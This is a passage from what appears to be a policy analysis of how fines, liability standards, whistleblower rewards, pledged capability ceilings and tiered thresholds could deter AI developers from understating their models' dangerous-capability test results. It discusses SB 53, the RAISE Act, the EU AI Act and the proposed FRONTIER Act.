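Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

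The EU can punish a weak test even if the developer describes it honestly. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, so a careless evaluation could break the law. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete information or refusing it access to the model. If officials ask for every test run, a developer that leaves out the one that crossed the threshold risks a fine.

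In the United States, a federal law could override the state laws, but Congress has not passed one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Such an order can lead to lawsuits but doesn't repeal state laws.

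Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require annual audits of large developers and stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets of that ban. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

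The table applies each maximum fine to the payoff example, treating euros and dollars as equal.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | What would make the strong test worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 47 violations, even if discovery is certain |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 17 violations, even if discovery is certain |
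| EU AI Act, developer with turnover up to €500 million | In force | €15 million | More than one fine, even if discovery is certain |
| EU AI Act, developer with turnover of €10 billion | In force | €300 million | A 16% chance of discovery |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $1 million per violation per day | A violation lasting 47 days if discovery is certain, or 467 days if it has a 10% chance |

### What the regulator must prove

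To fine a developer whose model is found to be over the threshold, the regulator may have to prove that the developer meant to understate the result, or at least that it was careless. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering that a dangerous model got through, and the regulator can then prove intent in 20% of cases and negligence in 60%. The developer's chance of being fined is 10% if the law requires intent and 30% if it requires only negligence, so the fine needed to deter understatement is much larger under the intent standard.

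| What the regulator must prove | Chance of a fine if the model is over the threshold | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 10% | $467 million |
| Negligence | 30% | $156 million |
| Only that the result was wrong | 50% | $93 million |

The California and New York bans on misleading statements are closest to a negligence standard. The exception applies only if the developer was both honest and reasonable, so a developer that sincerely believed the result of a careless test could still be liable.

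Under strict liability, a wrong result is enough, as it was for Hyundai and Kia. This standard removes the advantage of staying ignorant, but it also penalises honest mistakes. Suppose that a strong test misses one dangerous model in ten. The developer then crosses the threshold 27% of the time, and the strong test is worthwhile when

0.27 × 0.5 × F ≥ 0.27 × $40 million + $2 million.

The fine must be about $95 million, and even a developer that always runs the strong test will pay about $1.4 million in fines per model on average. A large company can treat this as a cost of business, but a small one could go bankrupt despite doing everything right.

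Strict liability also needs a clear definition of a wrong result. If any higher score obtained later makes a result wrong, new elicitation techniques will turn some honest results into violations. Under a fairer rule, a result would be wrong only if the same weights could have scored higher with methods known at release and a stated budget for the attacker.

### Corrections and confessions

A duty to correct would require a developer that learns of a higher score to publish it. This could warn defenders even after the model's release. The duty should also apply when an outsider sends the developer credible evidence, because otherwise it would reward developers that never retest.

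Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires developers to correct a test result. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information, but that penalty applies to a disclosure statement about the developer's owners, addresses and contacts.

A developer that discovers its own mistake after release may keep quiet if admitting it brings the full fine. With a $93 million fine and a 50% chance of exposure, the expected fine for keeping quiet is about $47 million. A regulator that wants developers to confess has to set the fine for confessing below that, perhaps at $40 million.

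But a developer choosing a weak test can plan to use the same discount. If it expects to learn after release whether its model was over the threshold, it has a 30% chance of paying $40 million, or $12 million on average. That is less than the $14 million cost of the strong test, so the discount removes the deterrent.

The regulator can solve this by starting with a higher fine. If the full fine is $200 million, staying silent costs a developer $100 million on average. The regulator can then accept $60 million from a developer that confesses, which makes confessing cheaper than silence but still brings the average cost of the weak test to $18 million. A developer that corrects its result before publishing the weights should not be fined, because the public has lost nothing.

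### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

The developer's own testers are the people most likely to know about a discarded run. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

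Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If an employee proves that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The California Legislature removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover an outside tester hired by the developer. A poor test that breaks no rule can also be hard to report, because the employee needs evidence of a specific danger and the test may have been too weak to provide any. The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

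SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. If the prospect of a reward raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%, the fine needed in the example would fall from $467 million to $156 million. But a reward set at a fifth of the fine would be at most $200,000 under SB 53, which may not persuade someone to risk a career in a small industry.

Rewards can also encourage people to wait until reporting a violation would earn them more, or to report honest disagreements about method. A regulator could pay only for evidence that leads to a penalty and pay most for reports that arrive before release.

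### Pledging a limit in advance

In the 1990s Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a way to regulate banks' trading without judging their risk models. A bank would pledge a limit on its trading losses for the next quarter and hold at least that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty.

A simple version shows how this could produce an honest estimate. Suppose that each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents a quarter, and that the bank pays $2 for every dollar it loses beyond its limit. Raising the limit by a dollar costs the bank 2 cents for certain, and saves it $2 if its losses go over. The bank does best to raise the limit until the chance of exceeding it is

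0.02 ÷ 2 = 1%.

The regulator gets a 1% estimate by setting the penalty and doesn't need to examine the bank's model. Under the traffic-light system, by contrast, a bank that understated its risk enough could still save capital, even at the highest multiplier. The pledge's main weakness is that the bank owes the penalty just after a large loss. A bank close to failure might pledge a low limit and gamble, because it could not pay the penalty anyway.

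An AI developer could pledge a ceiling on what attackers can get out of its model, for example that nobody with a €1 million budget will score above 59% on a particular hacking test within two years of release. Outsiders would try to beat the ceiling, and the developer would pay for every point they scored above it. The regulator would not have to inspect the original test or prove why it was weak.

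Suppose that models over the threshold beat the ceiling by 5 points on average, and that outsiders have a 50% chance of showing this. The strong test is worthwhile if the penalty per point, r, satisfies

0.3 × 0.5 × 5 × r ≥ $14 million,

which requires about $19 million per point.

The idea transfers only partly to AI. A bank's losses appear in its accounts, but a model's hidden ability appears only if someone spends time and money looking for it. The regulator could give outsiders who find such an ability a share of the penalty, if they submit their methods privately instead of publishing instructions for making the model dangerous. The developer might also be unable to pay the penalty. It could deposit the money before release or buy insurance, and an insurer would have its own reasons to examine the tests.

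More fundamentally, a bank gains from every reduction in its limit, because it needs less capital, whereas a developer only needs to get below the threshold. Developers whose models could reach 40% and 57% might both pledge 59%, since a lower pledge would add risk without any benefit. The pledge would still discourage them from publishing a model that could reach 64%, but it would reveal little about models below the threshold. Lighter duties for lower pledges would give developers a reason to be more precise.

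### Four small steps or one large one

Under a single threshold, a developer can avoid a large cost by understating its score by a few points. If crossing 60% costs $40 million, a developer whose model can reach 62% saves the full $40 million by reporting 59%.

Suppose the regulator instead sets thresholds at 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, and each one adds $10 million of duties. The same model crosses three of them and costs its developer $30 million. Reporting 59% now saves only $10 million. If a strong test has a 30% chance of moving a model across one extra line, its expected cost falls from $14 million to

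0.3 × $10 million + $2 million = $5 million.

The fine needed at a 10% chance of discovery falls from $467 million to about $167 million. The new fine is more than a quarter of the old one because the developer still saves the $2 million cost of the test.

Small steps do much less to discourage a crude understatement. A developer that tests the refusing version of its model and reports 38% stays below every line and saves the full $30 million. Steps are therefore most useful alongside minimum testing requirements that rule out the crudest tests.

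More thresholds also mean more disputes. An understatement of 3 points helps only developers whose models are between 60% and 63% when there is one threshold, but it helps those in four such ranges when there are four. If models are spread evenly, four times as many developers can each gain a quarter as much, so the total reward for small understatements stays the same. Chance will also push more results across a threshold. The US gas guzzler tax has many steps, and car makers still designed cars to finish just on the lower-tax side of them.

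The duties at each step also have to be useful. A regulator could require an outside review of the test at the lowest step, a full retraining test by outsiders at the second, a staged release at the third, and proof of tamper resistance at the top. But if nobody can provide that proof, developers can't openly release a model that reaches the top step, and the rule again has a single large threshold, at 65%.

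### Tamper resistance for every model

A regulator could require tamper resistance at every capability level, so that a developer would gain nothing by making its model look weak.

This would be expensive for harmless models. Suppose the duty costs $40 million per model, and prevents $1 billion of harm from each dangerous one. Even if the capability test were useless, the universal duty would be worth its cost only when the share of dangerous models, p, satisfies

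p × $1 billion ≥ $40 million,

or when at least 4% of the covered models are dangerous. Among models near the frontier the share may be higher than that. Among all the open models that companies, universities and hobbyists publish, it is probably far lower.

A light duty would be easier to justify. Removing a model's refusals takes little effort, so a regulator could ask most developers to do that and publish the resulting scores. It could require the full proof only for stronger models. It could also use training compute to decide which developers must provide the full proof, since a developer can't lower that figure by testing badly. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model made dangerous by specialist training could be exempt.

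A universal duty would also give developers a new test to weaken. They would want their safeguards to look durable, so they might try only one retraining method or stop after a few hundred steps. In the 2026 experiment by Rosati and colleagues on a model with filtered training data, a tester who retrained only the original weights would have overestimated the protection. The regulator would still need to require a minimum effort to break the safeguards, as well as attempts by outsiders.

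### Would heavy penalties backfire?

Critics of heavy penalties can argue that developers will respond by testing less, because a strong test leaves a record of what they knew. Dye's finding about damages for concealment gives this some support.

The risk of weak testing is greatest if a law punishes false statements but doesn't require a test. A regulator can reduce this risk by fining developers that skip required work, and by not fining those that did the work and kept complete records if unexpected capabilities are found later. Some developers would then do only what the specification required, but this would still be better than rewarding them for not looking for capabilities.

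Heavy fines could also lead developers to publish less. Suppose a small laboratory values an open release at $500,000 and sees a 1% chance of a $93 million fine. The expected fine is $930,000, so the laboratory keeps the model private even though it is almost certainly harmless. Basing fines on revenue would help. The EU does this in part, since its maximum fine rises with revenue but is never below €15 million. The New York State Senate bill exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Neither approach is ideal, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small developer or a university publishes it.

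Developers may be more careful about what they write than about what they release. They could replace scores with vague assurances that are hard to prove false. Requiring them to report refusal rates, attempts, retraining and discarded runs would make this harder. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator may be able to check it later.

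A developer that moves abroad could still face penalties. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and the EU bases its fines on worldwide turnover. A company that sells access to its models would have to give up customers to avoid these laws. A developer that only publishes weights has less to lose, because people can download them from another country and a regulator may find no local assets to collect a fine from. Penalties will therefore work best on open-weight developers that also sell access to their models.
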